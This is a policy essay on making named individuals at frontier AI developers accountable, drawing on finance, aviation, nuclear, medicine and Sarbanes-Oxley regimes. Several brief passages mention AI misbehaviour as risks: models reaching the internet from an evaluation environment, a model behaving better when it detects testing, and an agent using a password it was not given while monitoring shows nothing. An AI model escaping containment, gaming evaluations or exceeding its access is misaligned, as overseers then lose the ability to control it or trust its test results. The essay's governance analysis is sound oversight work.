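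Hong Kong's rules are simpler. A securities firm must identify at least one manager for each core function, such as risk management or information technology, and send the regulator an organisation chart. One person can cover several functions. By March 2018, a year after the rules began, firms had named about 10,600 managers. One of the five outcomes in Singapore's guidelines is that a firm clearly identifies the senior managers responsible for its core functions. The regulator can't penalise anyone under the guidelines, but a firm that neglects them may get a worse risk assessment. PA Consulting found that firms tend to implement guidelines more flexibly than rules.

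Flexibility makes sense for thousands of financial firms that range from global banks to small advisers. Frontier developers are few and make much the same decisions, so a short mandatory list would fit them fairly well. It would also prevent a developer from omitting an awkward item, such as the decision to begin a training run.

Financial firms seem to value clear responsibilities more than any other part of these regimes. Every firm that PA Consulting interviewed described them as the most useful part, and one executive said that the SMCR "stops finger pointing". This praise is fairly credible. The interviewees were senior people at regulated firms, who might be expected to sound supportive, but they complained freely about the paperwork, the references and the slow approvals.

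American aviation rules concentrate responsibility in one person. The Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines, and since 2024 also charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers, to identify an "accountable executive". This person must have final authority over operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety, so an airline cannot give the role to a safety chief with no budget. The executive signs the company's safety policy, regularly reviews its safety performance, and must direct action if it is poor. The company must also specify which managers below the executive can decide that a safety risk is acceptable.

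### Proposals for AI developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to a responsibilities map for AI. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks. The board, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company manages these risks. Executives who run activities such as research and product development are responsible for managing the risks they create. At least one other executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors the risk management. Somebody such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether it is adequate. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information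 and computing power.

Banks use a similar structure, the "three lines of defence", in which business units are responsible for their own risks, risk and compliance departments monitor those risks, and internal auditors check both. *Banking on cultural change* reports that in practice it is often unclear whether a compliance department only helps business units follow the rules or also oversees them, and that rigid separation can stop information about risks from passing between departments. The EU code could have the same problems because it assigns kinds of responsibility without listing particular decisions. A signatory could probably comply without recording who may start a training run. Both the commitment and the fines under the Act also apply only to the company.

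The framework officer proposed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's federal blueprint is a smaller step. The blueprint would cover more developers than the main duties in the state laws do, including well-funded companies with little revenue. A company would qualify if it had trained, or started to train, a model that reaches the state laws' computing threshold and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The framework would have to state when the company must stop development or deployment, so the officer would presumably have to make sure it stops.

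But the blueprint doesn't specify that the officer has any power over money, staff or the chief executive. Such an officer could be like a head of safety whom a founder can replace. A legislature could fix this by copying the aviation definition, but then the accountable person would almost certainly be the chief executive. It could instead keep a separate safety officer and require the chief executive to record any decision to overrule that officer.

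*Who Can Say No?* develops this second idea by proposing that every consequential decision have a named owner and that the developer write a record before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The outcome would be added later. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary with the owner's name but not the names of the people who objected, so that junior staff could object without facing consequences for it.

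The proposal covers much more than releases, because earlier decisions may make a release almost inevitable before the chief executive approves it. These include which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. It also includes a register of AI agents, in which each agent has a named owner, a written purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Otherwise an agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

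A decision record would fill a gap, since the SMCR's documents show who runs an area but not what they decided. It could also create a lot of paperwork, because hundreds of decisions may precede a release and the developer would have to work out which ones are consequential. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the idea. They sensibly suggest that the developer publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, as a check on whether the paperwork matters.

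### A map for an invented developer

Ketterby is an invented frontier developer. Its map combines the British tools with these proposals, and a real company would need more detail.

| Function | Responsible person | What it includes | Who can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run approval | Head of research | Starting, continuing or stopping a large run; forecasting what the model may be able to do | Head of safety |
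| Risk testing | Head of safety | Choosing the tests and the time they need; deciding whether results still apply after the model changes | Safety director on the board |
| Internal deployment | Chief technology officer | Which staff and agents may use an unreleased model, and with what permissions | Head of safety |
| Release | Chief executive | The final decision, the safeguards, and withdrawal if necessary | Head of safety |
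| Security of model weights | Head of security | Controlling access; detecting theft | Outside security assessor |
| Incident response | Chief operating officer | Shutting systems down, investigating, preventing further harm | Head of security |
| Safety budget | Chief executive | Money, staff and computing power for safety work | Head of safety |
| Contact with regulators | General counsel | Accurate reports on time; passing regulators' concerns to the board | Safety director on the board |

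The chief executive is responsible for both the release and the safety budget. If different people held these responsibilities, the person approving a release could blame thin testing on whoever had refused to pay for more. The chief technology officer doesn't run incident response, because many incidents will involve internal uses that he approved, and he would be tempted to classify them as minor. The safety director, a non-executive, protects the head of safety's independence, including her pay and job, and hears from whistleblowers. Both tasks come from the British list.

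Most of the difficulty lies at the boundaries between rows. Suppose Ketterby's safety team finishes testing a model on 1 March. On 10 March the researchers train it further to improve its coding, which also makes it much better at hacking, and on 20 March the chief executive releases it. The head of safety can say that she tested the model she received. The head of research can say that testing isn't his job, and the chief executive can say that he had a clean report. Ketterby's map therefore needs a rule that the head of research must report every change to a tested model. The head of safety must then decide whether the old results still apply, and the chief executive can't release the model until she has answered. If Ketterby had divided the work between research and safety without clearly giving this step to either, under the FCA's approach both managers would be jointly responsible for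 the gap.

Handover notes matter here too. If the head of safety leaves on 12 March, her note to her successor should include any suspicion that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, even if no test result proves it. Absences need stricter treatment than in banking. A British bank usually doesn't have to send the FCA a revised statement for a temporary absence of up to 12 weeks, but New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, so Ketterby names a deputy for every row.

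Ketterby also keeps a decision record for the release itself. Suppose the head of safety asks for three more weeks of testing and the chief executive allows one. The record contains her request, her reasons, his reply and when he gave it. If the model later causes harm, a regulator can see that she objected and judge whether his reasons were sensible given what he knew.

### Scapegoats and shared decisions

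Critics of these regimes doubt that a map of responsibilities can describe how a large company makes decisions. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that individual accountability overlooks the collective decisions that are common in sophisticated firms. In its Australian example, the chief operating, financial and technology officers often negotiated and signed off an administration agreement together. *Banking on cultural change* adds that assigning responsibility is harder in firms with matrix management, where an employee may report to several managers. It is also harder among the many teams behind a frontier model, and a company that is legally required to name one person may name whoever is convenient.

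The British regime offers part of the answer by letting senior managers share a responsibility. Under the FCA's guidance, each of them is then individually responsible for all of it. Each of the three Australian executives would have to answer for the agreement, and none could escape by pointing to the other two. The parliamentary commission that recommended the SMCR called this excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express Defence", after Agatha Christie's novel in which the suspects all took part in the killing. The rule can be harsh on someone who played a small part, such as a finance chief who looked only at the price. Whether that person deserves a penalty depends on the fault standard.

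Seniority rules offer some protection against companies naming whoever is convenient. A bank that gave a prescribed responsibility to someone without the authority to carry it out would go against the FCA's guidance, and the regulator could see this from the bank's responsibilities map. A regulator of AI developers would have to look beyond job titles, since a "head of safety" may run a large department or advise a founder who ignores her. *Who Can Say No?* suggests asking whether anyone has ever used the power to stop a project, or at least tested it while an outsider watched.

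Records can protect subordinates as well as expose them. If nobody records how a decision was made, the blame may fall on the engineer who ran the last test, because her name is on the file. A decision record lets an investigator see that she warned her manager, who went ahead anyway. *Who Can Say No?* would have reviewers judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so that a reasonable choice is defensible even if it turns out badly. This works only if staff write down objections before the decision, because a company can add them afterwards to make it look as though it listened.

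The proposal accepts that a complex failure won't always trace back to one person, and it doesn't seek to make a single owner take the blame for a whole institution. The company can still answer for the harm in such cases. The proposal also warns that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Several of PA Consulting's interviewees said that the SMCR had made decisions more conservative, and one said that people sometimes hesitated to take on responsibilities they would once have volunteered for. The rules are meant to make frontier developers somewhat more cautious, but a company is worse off if it can't find anyone good to run its safety tests.

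British regulators show little sign of having used the SMCR to pick scapegoats. HSF Kramer says that they have taken markedly less action against individuals than people expected, and that the regime's practical value may lie in helping firms to set out responsibilities and notice where this is difficult. But the small number of public penalties doesn't prove that scapegoating is rare. One of PA Consulting's interviewees said that firms now investigate and censure their own staff for breaches. Outsiders see little of how fairly they do it. A regulator of AI developers could ask to see a sample of the developers' internal disciplinary cases.

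Suppliers are harder to fit into a map. HSF Kramer points out that banks increasingly depend on technology companies too large for any one bank to control, so it is questionable to put all the blame on a manager at the bank. AI developers rely on outsiders too. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's evaluation environment. A developer's manager can't run a contractor's network, but someone at the developer has to choose the contractor, check that the environment is secure and decide whether to put a capable model in it. At Ketterby the head of safety does this, because choosing the environment is part of risk testing.

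## Vetting, licensing and barring people

A responsibilities map records who has a job, but it doesn't stop a company from giving the job to the wrong person. Ketterby could fill every row of its map and still have a head of safety who hid test results at her last company, or who has never run a serious evaluation. Some industries therefore check people before they take certain jobs, keep checking them afterwards, and can bar them from the whole industry.

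### The fit and proper test

Under the SMCR, a bank must satisfy itself that a candidate for a top post is fit and proper before applying for approval, and the regulator then makes its own judgment. The FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026) lists three main considerations: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness.

Honesty has by far the longest list of relevant matters, including criminal convictions, investigations by any regulator or professional body, whether the person has been dismissed or asked to resign, and whether they have been truthful with regulators. A conviction doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. The FCA considers how serious it was, how long ago it happened, whether it bears on the job and whether the person has reformed. Competence covers training, experience and whether the candidate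 has enough time for the job. Financial soundness covers unpaid court debts and bankruptcy, but having little money doesn't in itself count against anyone.

A similar test would have been awkward to apply to Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. The board had dismissed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, though outside lawyers later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. A regulator vetting his return would have had to look into the dismissal, and could hardly have finished in the five days the company took to reinstate him.

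### Approval by the regulator or by the employer

For staff below the top tier, the bank applies much the same criteria and issues the certificate itself. It must repeat the assessment every year, according to Alleyne's *SMCR Reform in 2026*, although the British government plans to remove this system from statute and let the regulators design something lighter. The FCA wants assessors to have an up-to-date description of the person's job, so that they judge the person's current work.

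Approval by the regulator is more independent, but it is slow and needs expert officials. British law has traditionally allowed up to three months for a decision, and a frontier developer may release a new model in that time. The regulator also takes some of the blame if a person it approved proves unfit for the role. An employer can decide faster and sees the person's work every day, but it has little incentive to fail a star researcher. *Banking on cultural change* warns that firms may treat vetting as a box-ticking exercise, because their commercial interests differ from the regulator's aims.

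Ketterby could use both. A regulator would approve the handful of people on Ketterby's responsibilities map, and Ketterby would certify perhaps a few hundred others, such as those who design tests for dangerous capabilities, can copy model weights, or can change AI agents' permissions.

### References and bans

Vetting works better when a previous employer has to reveal what it knows. A British bank must seek a reference covering the past six years, and the former employer must disclose breaches of the conduct rules and any related disciplinary action. Alleyne notes that this duty overrides a settlement that promised the employee a kinder reference. If the former employer discovers misconduct later, it has to correct the reference. A similar duty to correct references would help with AI researchers who change jobs before any harm appears. But a company could use a bad reference to punish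 someone who had raised an alarm, so a reference rule for AI companies would need to give the employee a right of reply.

The British regulators can withdraw a senior manager's approval, and a firm that finds grounds for withdrawal must tell the FCA. They can also issue a prohibition order, which bans a person from some or all regulated financial work at any firm, even if the person never held a post that needed approval. Breaching the order is a criminal offence. Ireland's central bank has similar powers but rarely uses them. By 2023 it had prohibited nine people under a fitness regime dating from 2010 and disqualified 17 under a separate procedure dating from 2004.

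### Nuclear operators

American nuclear regulation goes further by examining the people at the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators and the senior operators who supervise them. Candidates need several years of related experience and then extensive training. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, the examination includes 75 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 80 per cent, a walk through the plant, and a test on the plant's simulator. Senior operators answer another 25 questions and must score at least 70 per cent on those.

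A reactor operator's licence is valid at only one plant and expires after six years, or when the operator leaves the job. Operators must pass an operating test every year, and complete requalification training and see a doctor every two years. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, plants draft about nine in ten of the exams and the NRC approves them, but NRC examiners run all the operating tests for new applicants.

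Most people who work in the industry hold no such licence. Before 1991 the NRC could act against them only through their employer, for example by ordering a plant to remove someone. When it sought more power, the NRC cited cases in which unlicensed staff had falsified records, lied to it and interfered with an investigation. Its deliberate misconduct rule now covers employees of nuclear companies and of their contractors. Under the eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, they may not knowingly cause a company to break an NRC requirement, or submit information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. Misconduct counts even if someone detects it before it causes a violation.

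The NRC can bar an offender from the industry for a fixed period or permanently. If the violation was wilful or public safety requires it, the ban can start before any hearing. The person can ask for the ban's immediate effect to be set aside, and the presiding officer generally has to decide within 15 days.

The NRC's deliberate misconduct rule requires actual knowledge, so it doesn't cover people who deliberately avoid learning the truth. In 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for five years, alleging that he had helped to submit information he knew was inaccurate or incomplete. A jury later convicted him of making false statements, but the NRC's licensing board could not treat the verdict as proof of actual knowledge, because the jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the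 Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) records that the commission considered adding "deliberate ignorance" to the rule and decided that the standard was too subjective. The NRC doesn't need to show deliberate misconduct to act against licensed operators. Its staff explained that it can act against them for breaking any applicable requirement, so licensing people gives the regulator more power over them.

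Bans are rare here too. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* counts 73 of the more serious enforcement actions in 2024, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) gives a total of 71 for 2025. Only one of the 2024 actions barred a person. It banned a manager for three years for deliberately telling a radiographer to work without a second qualified person present. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* also describes a technician at a Georgia plant who copied old radiation surveys instead of entering the areas to do new ones. He received only a notice of violation, which seems lenient for faking a safety check.

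### Medicines and engineering

A European medicine manufacturer can't put a batch on the market until an individual called a Qualified Person has cleared it. The EU's 2001 directive on human medicines requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. That person normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, plus two years' practical experience with an authorised manufacturer. They must attest in a register that the company made and checked each batch as the law and the medicine's approval require. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

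The Qualified Person has a stronger position than an adviser who can object to a release, because a batch can't be released without the Qualified Person's attestation, whereas a release goes ahead if an adviser says nothing. Regulators have already decided that the medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, so the Qualified Person only has to establish that the batch matches what they approved.

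In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, usually after a degree, two exams and four years of experience. An engineer who seals a design takes responsibility for work they did or closely supervised, and the board can revoke their licence for bad work. However, many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers or utilities, and an AI developer's staff would most naturally fall into this exempt group. Massachusetts narrowed its exemption after gas explosions near Boston killed one person in 2018. The gas company had planned its pipe work without a licensed engineer's seal. Licensing boards also have opponents. A Florida bill would eventually have eliminated the state's engineering board and moved its licensing powers to the state government, according to NSPE, the engineers' professional society.

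### Licences at a frontier developer

| Model | Who decides | What the person must show | Nearest job at Ketterby |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMCR approval | Regulator, after the firm | Honesty, competence, sound finances | Everyone on the responsibilities map |
| SMCR staff certification | Employer | The same | Staff who design risk tests or can copy weights |
| Reactor operator's licence | Regulator | Experience, health, written exam, simulator test | Staff who can shut down models and agents |
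| Qualified Person | Employer, with checks by the regulator | Science degree and practical experience | Person who clears each model version |
| Professional engineer | State board | Degree, experience, two exams | Engineer who approves a test plan or security design |

Incident response is the easiest job at Ketterby to examine. An examiner could stage an incident on a copy of Ketterby's systems, in which an AI agent starts using a password it shouldn't have while the monitoring software shows nothing wrong. The candidate would have to notice, cut off the agent's access without destroying the logs, and tell the right people. Ketterby could draft the exercise, as nuclear plants do, and a government examiner could approve and run it. A licence valid only at Ketterby makes sense because the candidate needs to know the company's own controls. But AI changes too quickly for requalification every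 two years to be enough, so licence holders would have to requalify after each major change to those controls.

Staff might also have to qualify before the model they will supervise exists. The NRC has this problem with reactors under construction, where candidates can't walk through the plant and may have no simulator to practise on. Its guidance on new reactor designs, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, covers exams tailored to each operator's role. An AI examiner could similarly concentrate on permissions, monitoring and shutdown, which change less between models than the models' abilities do.

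A Qualified Person at Ketterby would treat each version of a model as a batch. A version that researchers had trained further after testing, as in the earlier example, would need its own attestation. But models have no equivalent of a medicine's approval, since no regulator has decided what a safe model looks like. The attestation could establish only that Ketterby had followed its own safety framework for that version. That would still be useful, because skipping steps under pressure is a likely way for a framework to fail.

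An engineer's seal would require more, because the engineer vouches for the quality of the design. To seal a plan for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an engineer would have to judge that the tests were good enough, and experts still disagree about this.

The deliberate misconduct rule would be the simplest to copy. California, New York and Illinois can already penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a legislature could let a regulator bar any employee or contractor who knowingly caused such a breach. An evaluator who pasted last month's results into a new model's report could then be barred from working at any large developer, as well as fired. The ban would be harder to enforce than in nuclear power, where nobody may run a reactor without a licence, so the NRC knows where a barred person might look for work. Someone barred from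 the large AI developers could start a smaller one or move abroad.

### Recent proposals

Most American proposals of 2025 and 2026 would license organisations or systems, and say little about individual engineers. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which two members of Congress released on 4 June 2026, includes a licence for independent verification organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to models, which expressly created no mandatory licensing of AI development, according to ENR's *AI Legislation*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. Certified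 developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The New York State Assembly bill *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025) would license high-risk AI systems. The state would keep a record of the officers and directors of each company that held a licence. Keeping this record would identify them but would not test whether they were fit for the job. The bill was still in committee in January 2026.

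*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for individuals, which covers outside auditors. It proposes a basic accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited work such as technical analysis. An oversight body, modelled on the US body that supervises auditors of listed companies, could revoke accreditation. Auditors are a sensible place to start because outsiders must rely on their judgment and there are still few enough of them to train together. But the plan would not address an unfit head of safety inside the developer.

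### Whether a licence needs settled knowledge

The main objection to licensing AI staff is that an exam needs correct answers, and nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, or what to conclude when a model behaves well but may have detected that it is being tested. Nuclear operators, by contrast, learn thermodynamics and the procedures of a plant whose design hardly changes. If the largest AI developers wrote the exam, they would probably make their own methods the standard and keep out people who thought those methods were wrong.

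In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, decided that it was too early to license software engineers. American licensing boards still introduced a professional exam in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Few jobs required the licence, so low demand may have contributed to the failure, along with any lack of agreement about what software engineers should know.

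*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) adds that a licence certifies human judgment, which matters less if an AI system did the work. If an agent drafts a test plan and an engineer merely reads it, the engineer's exam results are weak evidence of the plan's quality. The paper suggests, among other things, a narrower credential for a particular way of working with AI. An evaluator might qualify by finding errors that an examiner has planted in an agent's report.

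A regulator can still judge honesty without settling any of this. The FCA's case against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, was based on a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts in finance without having to decide whether he was good at running a bank. An AI regulator could likewise bar an executive who had concealed a failed test, even if experts disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

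This reply is right, and it is enough to justify vetting senior managers and barring people who deceive regulators. It helps less with honest people who choose the wrong tests, which may be the more common problem at a frontier developer. For them, Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation standards that start with a basic level of competence and gradually rise. *Banking on cultural change* similarly argues for making banking more of a profession, with its own codes and continuing education, so that peers reinforce good conduct. Both approaches would let a field build its knowledge while it trains people, but neither could support a demanding exam in AI evaluation today.

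Vetting people for honesty is risky because words like "integrity" give officials a lot of discretion. Leaders of AI companies often argue in public with the governments that would vet them, and an official could present a political grudge as a concern about character. A legislature could reduce this risk by allowing refusal only for documented conduct, requiring written reasons and providing a quick appeal to an independent tribunal.

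## Signed statements by executives that safety rules were followed

A regulator depends on what a company tells it, even after vetting the company's executives for honesty. A signed attestation makes one named person vouch for a particular statement. If the statement is false, investigators already know who made it, and the signer can't say that it came from a committee.

The value of a signed statement depends on its wording. Suppose a law requires an AI company's chief executive to sign the sentence "The company completed every test in its safety framework." He is vouching for work he didn't do and could be wrong through no fault of his own. If he may add "to my knowledge", the statement is true as long as nobody has told him otherwise, so he can sign more easily if he asks fewer questions. A well-drafted law therefore also requires him to state what he did to find out. The penalty for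 a false statement ranges from a fine on the company to a prison sentence for the signer, and usually depends on whether the signer knew it was false.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

The most familiar attestations come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Leaders of both companies said they had not known about the false accounts. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign two attestations.

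Section 302 requires the two officers to state in each annual and quarterly report that they have read it. They must also state that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Without the qualifier "to their knowledge", they must state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they designed these controls so that important information would reach them, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They must also say that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

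The statements about controls make deliberate ignorance harder to use as a defence. An executive may truthfully say he never heard about a fraud, but if that is because the company had no way of telling him, he has signed a false statement about its controls. In an equivalent statement for an AI developer, the chief executive would state that he has set up a way for evaluators' warnings to reach him and has checked that it works.

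Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a shorter attestation than section 302 and carries criminal penalties. The officers state that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. The act doesn't qualify this statement with "to my knowledge", although many officers add the phrase, and a prosecutor must still prove that they knew the report didn't meet these requirements. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the false attestation was wilful. The SEC enforces section 302 through civil cases, and in 2016 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency can sue executives who sign false attestations as well as those who don't sign at all.

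### Signatures below the chief executive

The chief executive of a company with operations in fifty countries can't personally check all its accounts, so many companies collect signatures from the bottom up. Each quarter, the finance manager of a local unit signs a statement about that unit's figures for a divisional controller. The controller signs one for the chief financial officer, which gives the chief financial officer some basis for signing the public attestation. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require these lower-level signatures, but they help top executives show that they made inquiries.

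Statements lower in the chain can be much more specific than the final one. A local manager might state that she recorded sales in the quarter when they happened and knows of no secret agreements with customers. But the chain only passes on answers to the questions on the form, and people who sign the same form every quarter may stop reading it. The chain also depends on junior staff being willing to refuse to sign. An evaluator at Ketterby who won't sign for an incomplete test needs someone to take the problem to other than the manager who wants the signature.

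### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act's attestation rules. HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. According to the SEC's complaint of March 2003, senior officers told Scrushy they were worried about the attestations due in August 2002, and he agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings in future. He and the finance chief still signed the attestations.

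At the 2005 trial of Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's former chief executive, all five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers argued that these men had run the fraud, hidden it from him and then blamed him in return for lighter sentences. In June the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. His signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but the prosecution still had to persuade the jury that he knew they were false.

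Three months earlier, another jury had convicted WorldCom's former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who also said that he hadn't known about the fraud. His crimes came before the act, so prosecutors had no such attestation to use against him. In both trials, the outcome depended mainly on whether the jury believed the former colleagues who testified. The attestations had more effect on HealthSouth's finance officers, who were frightened enough to confront their boss. One of them, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to signing a false attestation.

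### Whether signatures changed accounts or prices

On 27 June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered chief executives and finance chiefs to swear that their companies' latest reports were accurate or explain why they couldn't. The order covered about 950 companies, all with revenue above $1.2 billion, and most had to answer by 14 August. This let economists test whether investors learned anything new from the signatures. If they did, a company's share price should have moved when its executives signed or failed to sign.

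Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no unusual price changes at nearly 700 companies with the August deadline, either at those whose executives signed or at the few whose executives did not. They suggested that investors could already tell which companies had unreliable accounts.

Other studies of the same order had different results. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) found that when companies signed, their shares rose and became cheaper to trade, a sign that investors worried less about hidden information. Hirtle (2006), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the 42 bank holding companies under the order and also found gains, which were larger at banks whose businesses were harder for outsiders to understand. This makes sense, since investors should learn more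 from a signature when they can't check the accounts themselves. But hundreds of companies signed at about the same time, and the whole American stock market rose by about 4 per cent on the day of the deadline, so the effect of the signatures is hard to isolate, and share prices are weak evidence either for or against it.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied more than 8,000 companies from 1987 to 2005. Managers' use of accounting estimates to make profits look better, for example by assuming that more customers would pay their bills, grew steadily until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and then fell. But after the act, managers more often changed the business itself to increase reported profits, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An attestation that the accounts are accurate doesn't cover such decisions. Similarly, an AI company that had to attest that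 it had completed its tests might choose easier ones.

The act also created a new regulator for auditors and strengthened audit committees, so we cannot attribute the change in accounts to signatures alone. There is also no good evidence that where people sign a form affects their honesty. A well-known 2012 study reported that people cheated less if they signed at the top instead of the bottom, but the same researchers later failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the study in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

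### New York's two forms

Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to file a yearly statement on cybersecurity. At first, the only statement they could file was that they complied. Companies that knew of a gap had no official form for admitting it, and some filed the statement anyway.

In November 2023 the department added a second form, for companies that did not materially comply with the rule. By 15 April each year, a company must now file either this form or the original one, which states that it materially complied during the previous year. To certify compliance, it needs enough data and documents to demonstrate it. To report noncompliance, it must identify each section it failed to comply with, describe the failure, and give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has already done so. The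 company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must both sign either form, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

The second form, which lets an executive report that the company did not comply, is the best idea in any of these regimes. Executives under pressure to certify compliance are more likely to tell the truth if they have that option, and the regulator gets a list of problems before they cause harm. False statements can also lead to penalties. In 2022 the cruise company Carnival, which held New York insurance licences, paid the department $5 million over cybersecurity failures that had made three years of its statements inaccurate. The company paid the penalty, rather than the people who signed the statements.

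The same department will run New York's new AI office, so it already has the experience to collect similar filings from frontier developers. But a large developer that admitted to not following its own framework would risk a penalty under the state AI laws. A legislature could reduce that penalty for developers that report and repair a failure before the regulator discovers it.

### Facebook's chief executive

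A regulator can also require attestations from a single company after a violation. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had breached an earlier order by deceiving users about their control over personal data. Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to a new 20-year order. Mark Zuckerberg has to attest every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. Compliance officers have to make the same attestations independently, so he can't just delegate the task to them. The commission warned that false statements would expose the signers to individual civil and criminal penalties.

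Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg personally liable for past conduct. Their objection was reasonable, since requiring him to attest to compliance in future quarters does not penalize him for that conduct. In 2023 the commission alleged that the company had also failed to comply with the new order, which the company disputed. The commission did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing falsely.

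If a state attorney general sued a frontier developer for not following its safety framework, a settlement could require the chief executive to sign statements of compliance for several years. This would not need a general law on attestations. The statements could be quite precise because they would cover the failures that led to the lawsuit, but they would begin only after the first violation.

### SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

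California nearly made attestations a general duty for AI developers. The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required two statements under penalty of perjury, the crime of lying under oath. In one, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have attested each year to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, that the developer was complying with the bill's safety duties.

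The other statement came before training. A developer could claim an exemption from many of the duties if it determined that the planned model would not have hazardous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. It had to state the basis for this determination under penalty of perjury, although the model did not exist yet. If the determination was wrong but made in good faith, the developer would still count as having complied, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

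Opponents of the bill made the perjury clause one of their main targets. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a commentary from Brookings (2024), a Washington research institute, describes how Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury. Brookings agreed, because a prosecutor in California must prove that the person wilfully stated something they knew to be false. It added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions.

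Wiener was right about honest mistakes, but the critics could have made a better argument from California's penal code, which treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. Sincere belief protects the signer, though an officer who signs "we complied with every requirement" without knowing whether it is true may not be protected. That rule seems fair for someone who could have checked, but it makes an unqualified statement about the work of a thousand people dangerous to sign.

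Brookings also reports a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. Even an investigation that ends without charges can be expensive and damaging, and officers might respond by refusing the job or having lawyers vet every statement. However, someone who lies about safeguards against mass casualties arguably does something worse than most people convicted of perjury.

Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a campaign group that supported the bill, explains that the amendments renamed the "certifications" as statements of compliance and sent them to the attorney general because the planned agency was also abolished. California's existing law on false documents still applied. Brookings doubted that the change would make much difference, because prosecutors rarely win perjury cases. The worries of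 officers at HealthSouth suggest that Brookings may underestimate how much the word "perjury" matters to a person about to sign.

Another amendment weakened the statement further by letting the attorney general seek the bill's main civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that filed a false statement could therefore have escaped those penalties if the attorney general discovered the lie before it led to either.

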